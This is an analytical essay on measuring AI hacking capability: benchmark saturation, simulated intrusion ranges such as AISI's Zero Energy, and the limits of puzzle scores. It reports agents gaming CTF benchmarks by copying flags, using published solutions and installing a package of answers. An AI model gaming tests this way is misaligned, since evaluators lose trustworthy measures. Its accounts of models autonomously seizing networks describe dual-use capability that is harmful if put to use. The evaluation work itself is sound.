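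The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, so the US models were ahead on both tests. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, even though it hadn't finished a single exploit on ExploitBench. Evidently the network didn't require exploits as difficult as the ones in V8. Failure at a skill rules out only the attacks that need it at that level, so Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench didn't prove that it couldn't complete an intrusion.

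### Tests that leading models have exhausted

Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to remain relevant for years, but it did so for less than two. Scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the problems that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials, and *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the set "no longer sufficiently informative". Anthropic left out the other five problems because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, a summary of its results.

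The sets built on real flaws didn't last much longer.

| Set | Best early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10% (early 2024) | 100% (April 2026, 35 of 40 tasks) |
| CVE-Bench | 13% (March 2025) | 90% (February 2026) |
| CyberGym | 22% (2025) | 83% (April 2026) |
| ExploitBench | 76% (July 2026, average of leading US models) | 100% (September 2026) |

*CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the 90% on CVE-Bench as OpenAI's result for GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, which had already concluded by the end of 2025 that public tests were "totally saturated". That may have been true of Armadin's specially trained agents, but it was premature for general models, since Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, solved only about half of CyberGym.

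OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its own CTF tasks as saturated and replaced them with six automated tests. The scores below are from the system card and from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's figures.

| Test | What it contains | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 39.0% |
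| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 flaws to find in two browsers' JavaScript engines | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyze without source code | 88.0% (99.2% within four attempts) |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 45.5% |

Astra left little or no room for improvement on two of the six benchmarks. It got full marks on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, though OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score, and it solved almost all of SRE-Bench when it had four attempts. ExploitGym can still measure improvement because scores are lower, partly because it gives no credit for partial progress. The original set, described in *ExploitGym* (2026), had 898 tasks.

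Irregular's results for the same model show a similar split between old and new tests. On the company's short tasks, Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research. On FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, it solved 86 of 226 challenges and none of the seven in the hardest tier. But nobody knows in advance how hard real systems will be to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and that the previous OpenAI model solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Apart from the top tier, the predictions were almost useless for judging what that model would find difficult. Cybench's human solving times predicted difficulty much better, but they don't exist for flaws that no person has found.

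### What saturation does to a representative set

Once models solve every test, the tests can no longer rule out any attack, because no failures remain. They provide only the weaker evidence of success. Models also become harder to compare. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar partly because many of the tests used to compare them were close to saturated. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

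Replacing the exhausted tests restores those comparisons but changes what the set represents. Evaluators look for tasks that models still fail, and those tend to involve the best-protected software. Four of OpenAI's six automated tests include flaws in V8, while none is built around web applications, the sole subject of CVE-Bench. Web applications still matter as much to criminals as they did before models learned to break into them. If anything, the skills dropped from the tests are the ones with which AI can now help attackers most. Anthropic's choices partly share this emphasis, since it also reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

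OpenAI's choice to test on browsers and operating systems is defensible, because its highest threshold for hacking ability concerns attacks on well-protected systems. Astra is the first of its models to reach that threshold. Browsers and operating systems are better than WordPress plugins for testing whether a model has reached it, but they are much less suitable for estimating how AI will affect everyday crime.

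As with Google's two task sets, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, so 42.4% on ExploitGym in September isn't a decline from 90% on CVE-Bench in February. AISI instead keeps the same tasks and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps old and new models comparable. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. But a determined attacker could easily use more tokens, and AISI accepts that its figures understate what models can do.

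A better way to preserve what a set represents is to apply the same rule for choosing tasks to new flaws. OpenAI did this with its internal version of ExploitBench, which uses the same browser engine but only vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym, describes a process for building tasks directly from the flaws OSS-Fuzz has found, so evaluators can add new ones from the same source.

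Even then, Astra's drop from 100% on the old set to 39.0% on the new one doesn't reliably measure how much it had memorized. OpenAI discusses the newer set in terms of complete exploits, whereas the 100% comes from a scale that gives partial credit. The newer flaws may also be harder. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to score both sets the same way and check their difficulty against people or against older models that had seen neither.

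## Running whole intrusions in simulated networks

A cyber range tests planning, memory and recovery from mistakes as well as individual skills. A short task, even a hard one, ends once the model has solved one problem, but an intruder who has just got into one computer still has most of the work ahead. They must find out what else is on the network, choose between leads, keep track of what they have learned, and notice when a plan has failed. AISI built its ranges because real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

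A model's ability to recover from mistakes can greatly affect how often it completes a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the model completes it in only 19% of attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If the model notices each failure and gets one more try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the attack 92% of the time. A model that recovers and one that doesn't would both score 95% if they were tested on each step separately with a single attempt. These figures are only an illustration, because the steps of a real attack aren't independent, but no set of short tasks would reveal the difference.

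### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI called its first two ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the American security firm SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for helping to design and build them.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The network has roughly 20 machines in four sections, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

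The designers of both ranges included a vulnerable route for the model to find, and nobody defends either network. The model also starts with access to the network, so neither range includes the phishing email or stolen password that begins many real attacks. Both ranges test at length what an attacker does after gaining access, the stage at which Missotten and colleagues thought benchmarks were weakest.

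Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. A newer version of the same model completed both ranges by May.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

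Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while AISI reported three in May, and that one success raised its rate by ten percentage points. Even the rise from three successes to six between versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, since two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version was probably better, though, because it also solved Cooling Tower.

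The results also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on its ranges, 40 times the limit it uses when estimating task length. Models kept getting further as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a tight limit can make progress between generations look smaller than it is. A failure at 100 million tokens is also weak evidence that the model would fail at 500 million.

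### What a count of steps measures

AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of complete attacks. The average is useful while no model can finish, because reaching step 16 is better than stopping at step 2. The average becomes harder to interpret once some attempts succeed.

On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of the ten Mythos attempts reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete attempts. The average rose by a little over a third, but a company under attack would care much more that complete takeovers went from none with Opus 4.6 to three in ten with Mythos Preview.

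Averaging the number of completed steps also counts every step equally. An attempt that completes 22 of 32 steps has completed 69% of them, but not necessarily 69% of the 20 hours of work. In Google's survey of past attacks, each of the seven phases accounted for between 3% and 36% of the cost, and the steps of a range may be just as uneven. If one hard step stops most attempts, a small improvement at that step lets more of them reach the easier steps after it, and the average rises sharply. An observer could easily mistake this for a general improvement in hacking.

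The number of steps also depends on how finely the designers divided each attack, so one step is 3% of The Last Ones but 14% of Cooling Tower. Without an estimate of how long each step takes, a step count can't be read as a share of the work, and percentages can't be compared between ranges.

The fixed order of the steps also means that a model stuck on an early step isn't tested on later ones. In the April tests on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The range was chosen to represent attacks on industry, but it mostly produced more evidence about office networks. With short tasks, the model could have failed the IT problems and still attempted the industrial ones.

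Much stronger evidence about industrial systems had appeared by the autumn. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. Anyone relying on Cooling Tower alone, with its three successes in ten, would have judged the risk to be much lower.

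The corporate range was also becoming too easy. By the Kimi K3 assessment in July, the leading US models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps on a company network. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be unable to distinguish between the most capable models.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planned way in

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the two main changes from The Last Ones are that the network has stronger security controls and that nobody planted a route through it.

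Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate parts, for corporate systems, management and research, and automated protection on the machines. The model started with a network connection but no login details. AISI told it only the goal: to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

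| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the model's failures don't show that it was incapable of the task.

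The most widely repeated figure was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes. That run cost about $50, and a typical run took almost three times as long. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months people spent building the network, which doesn't show how long people would take to attack it. There is no comparable human time for Zero Energy, and AISI can't say precisely how much harder it is than the earlier ranges.

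AISI expected Zero Energy to last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its toughest tests the first time. Success rates on the range no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less. Time and cost are close to what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to track with their price index, and here AISI could measure them directly instead of inferring them from puzzle scores.

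### The conditions of the test

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe what members of the public can do with them.
- Nobody, human or AI, was watching for the attack or responding to it.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
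- The machines had security updates only from before September 2026, while the test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

The last of these alters what the scenario represents. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The successes are therefore evidence about taking over a hardened network from the inside, but provide little evidence about breaking into one from the internet. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

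Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. The network's small size may have made the task harder or easier, since a small network has fewer weak points but takes less time to search. AISI also ran the models without human guidance, and thinks that guidance, a larger budget or better supporting software could all have improved the results.

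AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. One criterion for that threshold is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is nearly an example of this, and few scenarios match a company's threshold so closely. It would take a long argument to connect a score on browser flaws to the same criterion. Zero Energy fits "new" and "given only a high-level goal" better than "hardened" and "from start to finish", because of the missing protections and the unintended foothold.

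### Does a planted route make a range a puzzle?

A planted route makes a range easier to use because the designers know that a solution exists, can divide it into steps, and can give partial credit. It also makes the range more like a CTF puzzle. The model only needs to find what the designers thought of, and if it recognizes the test, it can assume that there is a way through and keep looking. A real intruder has no such assurance and has to decide when to give up and try another victim.

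This objection isn't very damaging to The Last Ones. Many real companies have weak points that lead from one machine to the next, and AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A network with a weak route through it is a reasonable test of that claim, though it would be a poor test of a claim about well-defended companies.

Leaving out the route also has drawbacks. Without a planned sequence of steps, it is harder to measure how close a failed attempt came. It is also harder to tell why the attempt failed, because the network might have no opening. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't have known whether the model was too weak or the network too secure. The Astra models' successes showed that the network could be breached, at least with the configuration mistake in it.

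That mistake shows that designers can leave an opening by accident. Real administrators make similar errors, so the opening wasn't unrealistic, but AISI had meant to represent a network without it. When a range has no planned solution, its builders also have no fixed expectation to compare results with, so a surprising success wouldn't stand out.

The main advantage of an unplanted range is that it can reveal abilities that a planted route doesn't require. Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. The range may be part of the reason, because a model that can succeed with familiar methods doesn't need to invent new ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, which suggests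 that the newer models are also better at this kind of work.

AISI strengthened the security and removed the planted route at the same time, so its results can't show how much each change added to the difficulty. Separating the two effects would require testing a hardened network with a planted route or a weak network without one.

### CyScenarioBench: several routes, taken from real incidents

*CyScenarioBench* describes how the company Irregular builds scenarios with more than one route, in four stages. Its researchers first analyze real incidents in depth. They then extract the decisions the attackers faced, what limited them, and the state of the systems around them. Next they draw an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal, with a branch wherever the attacker has a choice. Each point on the tree records the abilities the attacker needs there and what must already be true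 of the network. Finally, they build a new network that resembles a real organization's but isn't based on any published puzzle.

The method combines the main advantage of Google DeepMind's approach with that of a range. The attack is based on a real one rather than on what the designers found interesting, and the model can't succeed by remembering the original case. Irregular also keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data.

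The benchmark has three levels, each containing the one before.

| Level | What the model attempts | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One action | A basic skill | No sequence, and no need to adapt |
| Path | One branch of the attack tree | Planning and decisions over a long sequence | Only part of an operation |
| Campaign | A whole attack with several possible routes | Ability to adapt and recover through to the end | Hard to design, and at risk of contamination |

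Irregular records how a model fails as well as whether it succeeds. A model may lose track of earlier information, choose the wrong branch, follow a plan that leads to a dead end, or assume the network is in an impossible state. These records partly solve the problem with counting steps. Two models may both stop halfway for very different reasons, and a later version might easily fix one kind of error but not the other.

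The simulated organizations also include features that AISI's ranges lack. Some have employees, played by software, who vary in caution and respond to attempts to deceive them. Irregular bases their decisions on research into human behavior, though it is hard to judge from outside how closely they resemble real employees. Other organizations require the model to pick out useful information from recordings of meetings. The networks' monitoring tools react to what the attacker does.

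Irregular is mainly interested in attackers with little skill. An expert uses a model to work faster, but a novice may depend on it for the plan, including what to do when something goes wrong. A model that can complete an attack alone can plausibly guide a novice through the same attack, but only an uplift study with real novices would test this, because people can misunderstand or ignore good advice.

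In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 long scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. If that average weights all 11 scenarios equally, the model's success rate was only about 44% even on the seven it solved. "7 of 11" is the better summary if the attacker can keep trying, and "28%" is better if not.

On FrontierCyber, the set in which Irregular plants no flaws and defines no routes, the same model solved only 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. This fits the idea that planned routes make a test easier. But FrontierCyber's targets are current products with their normal defenses, while CyScenarioBench's networks contain weaknesses for the model to discover, so again the tests differ in both their targets and whether routes are planned.

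CyScenarioBench is weakest as a representative set at its first stage. In its description, Irregular doesn't name the incidents or give a rule for choosing them, so an outsider can't tell whether the 11 scenarios represent common attacks, the worst attacks, or the ones investigators happened to document well. Rodriguez and colleagues gave three criteria and a list of examples, which others could dispute. Keeping the networks private protects the test, but Irregular could presumably describe the kinds of victims and goals without giving away any solutions.

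Irregular also acknowledges that simulated organizations can't fully reproduce the complexity and human behavior of real ones, that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse, and that the benchmark doesn't properly test several AI agents working together.

### How much two or three networks can stand for

AISI had only two ranges in May, which it said was why it did not use them to estimate the length of task a model can complete. It has since built a series of harder ranges, the hardest being Zero Energy, but The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy are still far too few to average over.

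Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on Zero Energy, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all twelve runs used the same network, with the same configuration mistake, so they don't show how much the success rate would vary between networks. SaferAI left its victims' networks unspecified partly for this reason.

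Evaluators have an incentive to do many runs on few networks, because building a network takes far more work than adding runs. At the median price, twelve runs by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, whereas the network took five months to build. Less demanding networks are easier to get, and SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios. Buying some of these would add variety, but if many AI developers use the same ranges, their models may soon become familiar with them.

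The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy are also similar to one another. SpecterOps worked on all three, so they may share its design habits. None has real employees to deceive. The Last Ones and Zero Energy both end when the attacker controls all or part of the network, so they leave out the ransom demand, fraudulent payment or file theft that would make the attack worthwhile. SaferAI's nine scenarios vary far more in their attackers and aims, but nobody has run them as attacks.

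Zero Energy is a poor sample of typical networks because it has no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. It is a better example of a severe case, because it represents a company with valuable research and strong security, and skilled attackers have so far needed substantial resources to attack such targets.

One network is enough to answer some questions, such as whether AI can take over a hardened network without human help. It did so in all twelve runs, which shows that it can, whether or not the network was typical. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, but that floor applies only to their abilities in that environment. Their success rate against real companies could be lower.

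Estimating how many companies are at risk requires a sample of companies' networks, and the ranges AISI built for testing can't provide one. AISI plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy. The results will help compare the models but won't show how any of them would do on a different network.

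## Do scores on separate tasks predict whole intrusions?

Networks like Zero Energy take months to build, so most evaluators still rely on short tasks and infer from the scores how a model would do in a real attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defends this inference, calling carefully chosen CTF puzzles a "valuable proxy" for a model's potential in real attacks and adding that a well-structured series of them can simulate an attack chain. Irregular was more cautious. It combined scores on well-defined tasks with observations of real operations to argue that models' hacking ability had shifted.

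*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) takes the opposite view. An attacker in a real network has to find the vulnerable machines, use one break-in to reach the next machine, and cope with live defenses, none of which a typical puzzle requires. Other critics add that puzzle scores can also be too low, so a reader can't correct them just by lowering them.

The two sides are partly talking about different predictions. A score might correctly show which of two models is better at intrusions without showing how often either would succeed. The published evidence that scores predict which model is better is much stronger than the evidence that they predict success rates.

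### Why a score can be too high or too low

Like a range with a planted route, a puzzle guarantees a way in. The model also usually knows which program contains the flaw, and the flag confirms its success. Extra information can make a big difference. On BountyBench, o3 was much better at exploiting flaws when it had the details than at finding them. Contamination can raise scores further, since a model that remembers the answer can solve the puzzle without the skill being tested.

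Scores can also be too low because a model's performance depends on its agent software, which lets it run commands and see the results. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered GPT-4.1 in live hacking contests with two different agents. It solved 9.66% of the problems with one and 5.11% with the other. They also stopped each attempt at about $3, and reaching that limit was one of the most common reasons for failure. AISI says that its simple agent software, like its token limit, makes its scores understate what models can do. A criminal group could keep improving its setup, so it might get more out of the same model than these tests do.

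These errors don't cancel out, and no single correction would fix every score, because contamination mostly affects old public puzzles while small budgets matter most on long, difficult tasks.

### Contamination and unearned flags

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported early signs of contamination. An agent stuck on one puzzle produced flags belonging to others, so the researchers asked agents to submit flags without solving the puzzles. Some of those flags were correct.

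Lee and colleagues tested three models, each with two agents, on 180 problems from NYU-CTF-Bench, a public set from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They also entered the models and agents in five live contests in 2025, which used previously unpublished problems. Each combination of model and agent had three attempts per problem. The average success rate was 14.4% on the public set and 6.3% in the live contests.

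Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the live problems could have been harder. Ratings from a site that tracks competitions suggest that the two groups were broadly similar in difficulty, but the site rates whole contests rather than individual problems. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two causes.

They also told the models not to use any prior knowledge of a problem. Successes on the public set fell from 49 of 360 to 35 of 360, a drop of 29%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. The instruction may also have discouraged models from using general knowledge that any hacker would use.

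The evidence of cheating is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues gave one of the agents a web search tool, its success rate on the public set rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. In one case, it installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark.

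The three models finished in the same order on the old problems as in the live contests. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that public sets can still rank models, but three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six. The percentages also imply about 176 live problems, so each model's average was only about two problems higher than that of the model ranked below it.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges from four public sets, including Cybench. Two AI judges read the record of each attempt to determine whether the model had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. Security researchers then checked a tenth of the cases and mostly agreed with the judges.

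| How the model got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning that a person confirmed, with no visible attack | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Models got only 17 of the unearned flags from memory or web searches. In 151 cases, the challenge exposed the flag where the model could read it. New challenges would therefore fix contamination but not careless challenge design, which is the more common problem.

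If a model solves a puzzle by finding a password in an open file, an evaluator who uses the puzzle to measure skill at exploitation would draw the wrong conclusion, because the model never had to exploit anything. Real attackers also get in through this kind of carelessness.

Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (Milner and colleagues write these as percentages, but only percentage points fit their totals.) It also changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.88 on Cybench but about zero on the set from Hack The Box, a training company. All six models were among the strongest available, so modest corrections could easily reorder them. The size of the correction depended far more on the benchmark than on the model.

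Rewriting a challenge is another way to check whether a model really has the skill. *Capture the Flags* (2026) altered the code of 16 challenges from Cybench and another public set without changing what the code did, then tested 13 configurations of nine models. Combining several kinds of change sharply reduced performance. Some of that drop may reflect lost clues, such as familiar names in the code, but heavily disguised code is also harder to read even for a model that has never seen the original.

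### The same models on puzzles and on networks

The most direct way to test whether short tasks predict intrusions is to give the same models both. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, using knowledge questions, puzzles, ten small cyber ranges, and contests in which each side attacks the other while defending its own machine. They work for Alias Robotics, which sells a competing system, and two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1, are the company's own.

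| Model | Knowledge questions (CyberMetric) | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 46% | 50% |
| alias1 | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% | – |

Scores on knowledge questions were nearly useless for predicting scores on the other tests. Four models scored within two points of one another on the knowledge questions, but their Cybench scores ranged from 10% to 31%.

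Cybench scores were somewhat better predictors. Of the models that attempted the ranges, alias0 had the lowest Cybench score and also did worst on the ranges. But GPT-5 came third of four on Cybench and first on the ranges. It also did better than alias1 in the attack-and-defense contests, winning 40% and losing 20%, while alias1 won 25% and lost 30%.

The change at the top could easily be noise, because GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to be one range out of ten. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also used different agent software for the puzzles and the ranges, which may have affected the order too. In the attack-and-defense contests, they found that how well the model and agent matched could change results by a factor of up to 2.6.

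The company's commercial interest is a reason for caution, especially about its description of alias1 as balanced across all the tests. But these results don't obviously favor the company, since a competitor leads on both Cybench and the ranges.

Surprisingly, all four models with scores on both did better on the ranges than on Cybench. Longer exercises are evidently not always harder. Some of these ranges need only a few well-known methods, and all ten come from public sites, so contamination may also have raised the scores. "Range" describes a test's format, not its difficulty, so a model could do well on an easy range but fail at the difficult puzzles.

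AISI's longer ranges allow a similar comparison. Digital Watch reports scores on short expert-level tasks, and AISI has published results on The Last Ones, its 32-step company network.

| Model | Expert-level short tasks | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | 16 or fewer |

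Here scores on the expert tasks predicted results on the ranges quite well. The two models that scored around 70% could sometimes finish the attack, and the one near 50% couldn't. The task scores don't show which of the top two is better. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so two published scores for that model are further apart than the scores for it and GPT-5.5.

An evaluator who tested only easier tasks would have missed Mythos Preview's advantage on the range. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, and according to UC Today, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 scored about the same. But on the range, Mythos Preview completed three attacks and Opus 4.6 completed none.

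Even where short tasks rank models correctly, their scores don't give the success rate for a whole attack. If an intrusion required solving four independent problems as hard as AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 26% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 8%, close to their results on The Last Ones. But four was chosen afterwards because it fits, and the short tasks alone can't show which number to use. With two problems the rates would be 51% and 27%, and with eight they would be 7% and less than 1%.

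Larger gaps between models are easier to predict. The leading US models beat Kimi K3 on both browser exploits and a company network, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both FrontierCyber and Zero Energy. But a model that scores zero on short tasks can still complete a whole network attack, as Kimi K3 did once.

Whole-attack tests have also made one broad argument for scepticism out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve of its runs. Earlier, the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by TechInformed, had said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. It cited agents that lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from simple errors.

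### Asking experts to convert the scores

When there are too few results from whole attacks, an evaluator can ask experts what a puzzle score implies about them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), before SaferAI modeled its nine scenarios. In their scenario, a criminal gang sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom.

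The experts estimated the gang's chance of success at only one step, creating and deploying the malware once the phishing has worked. Forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI. Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts what the chance would be if the gang had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, then revised it.

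The average answers were 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it, so the higher range is effectively a prediction about the present. That range is so wide that a perfect score could mean AI makes the step anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

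Most of the disagreement was between the two groups. Group A thought many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought puzzles are isolated problems while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups had the same scores but disagreed about what they meant, so more scores wouldn't have resolved this.

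The discussions may also have contributed to the split. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. That person may have misunderstood the question, but people in small groups also tend to move toward one another's views. Only five people gave estimates for the harder puzzles. Some participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had led them to raise their estimates each time.

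Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTF tasks won't help with this problem. They recommend tests closer to the steps of an attack, especially uplift studies.

### Does the ability to attack imply a risk?

Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, security researchers at Cisco who took part in that workshop, raise a more basic objection in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). They argue that even an accurate measure of what a model can do is only part of a risk assessment, which must also consider how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise, or helps them avoid detection, and a benchmark score provides little information about any of these.

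Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write fluent emails, but the FBI's complaint center saw no notable rise in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. If losing free addresses reduces phishing that much, difficulty writing emails probably wasn't what limited criminals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong thing.

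Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test, with 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them, and 33% to 55% of their answers were correct. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate, because the models' help sped up familiar methods and was of little use to complete beginners.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the best reply to their own argument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. An ability that attackers ignore today may become attractive when it gets cheaper or easier to use. Broad testing gives early warning of these changes, while an evaluator who tests only what criminals already use will always notice them late. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that risk assessments are incomplete, but answer that researchers can't study everything and need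 some way to set priorities.

The reply is more convincing on how to decide what to monitor, but the objection is stronger against anyone who reports a monitoring score as an amount of risk. Two RAND studies show how quickly a judgment of moderate risk can become outdated.

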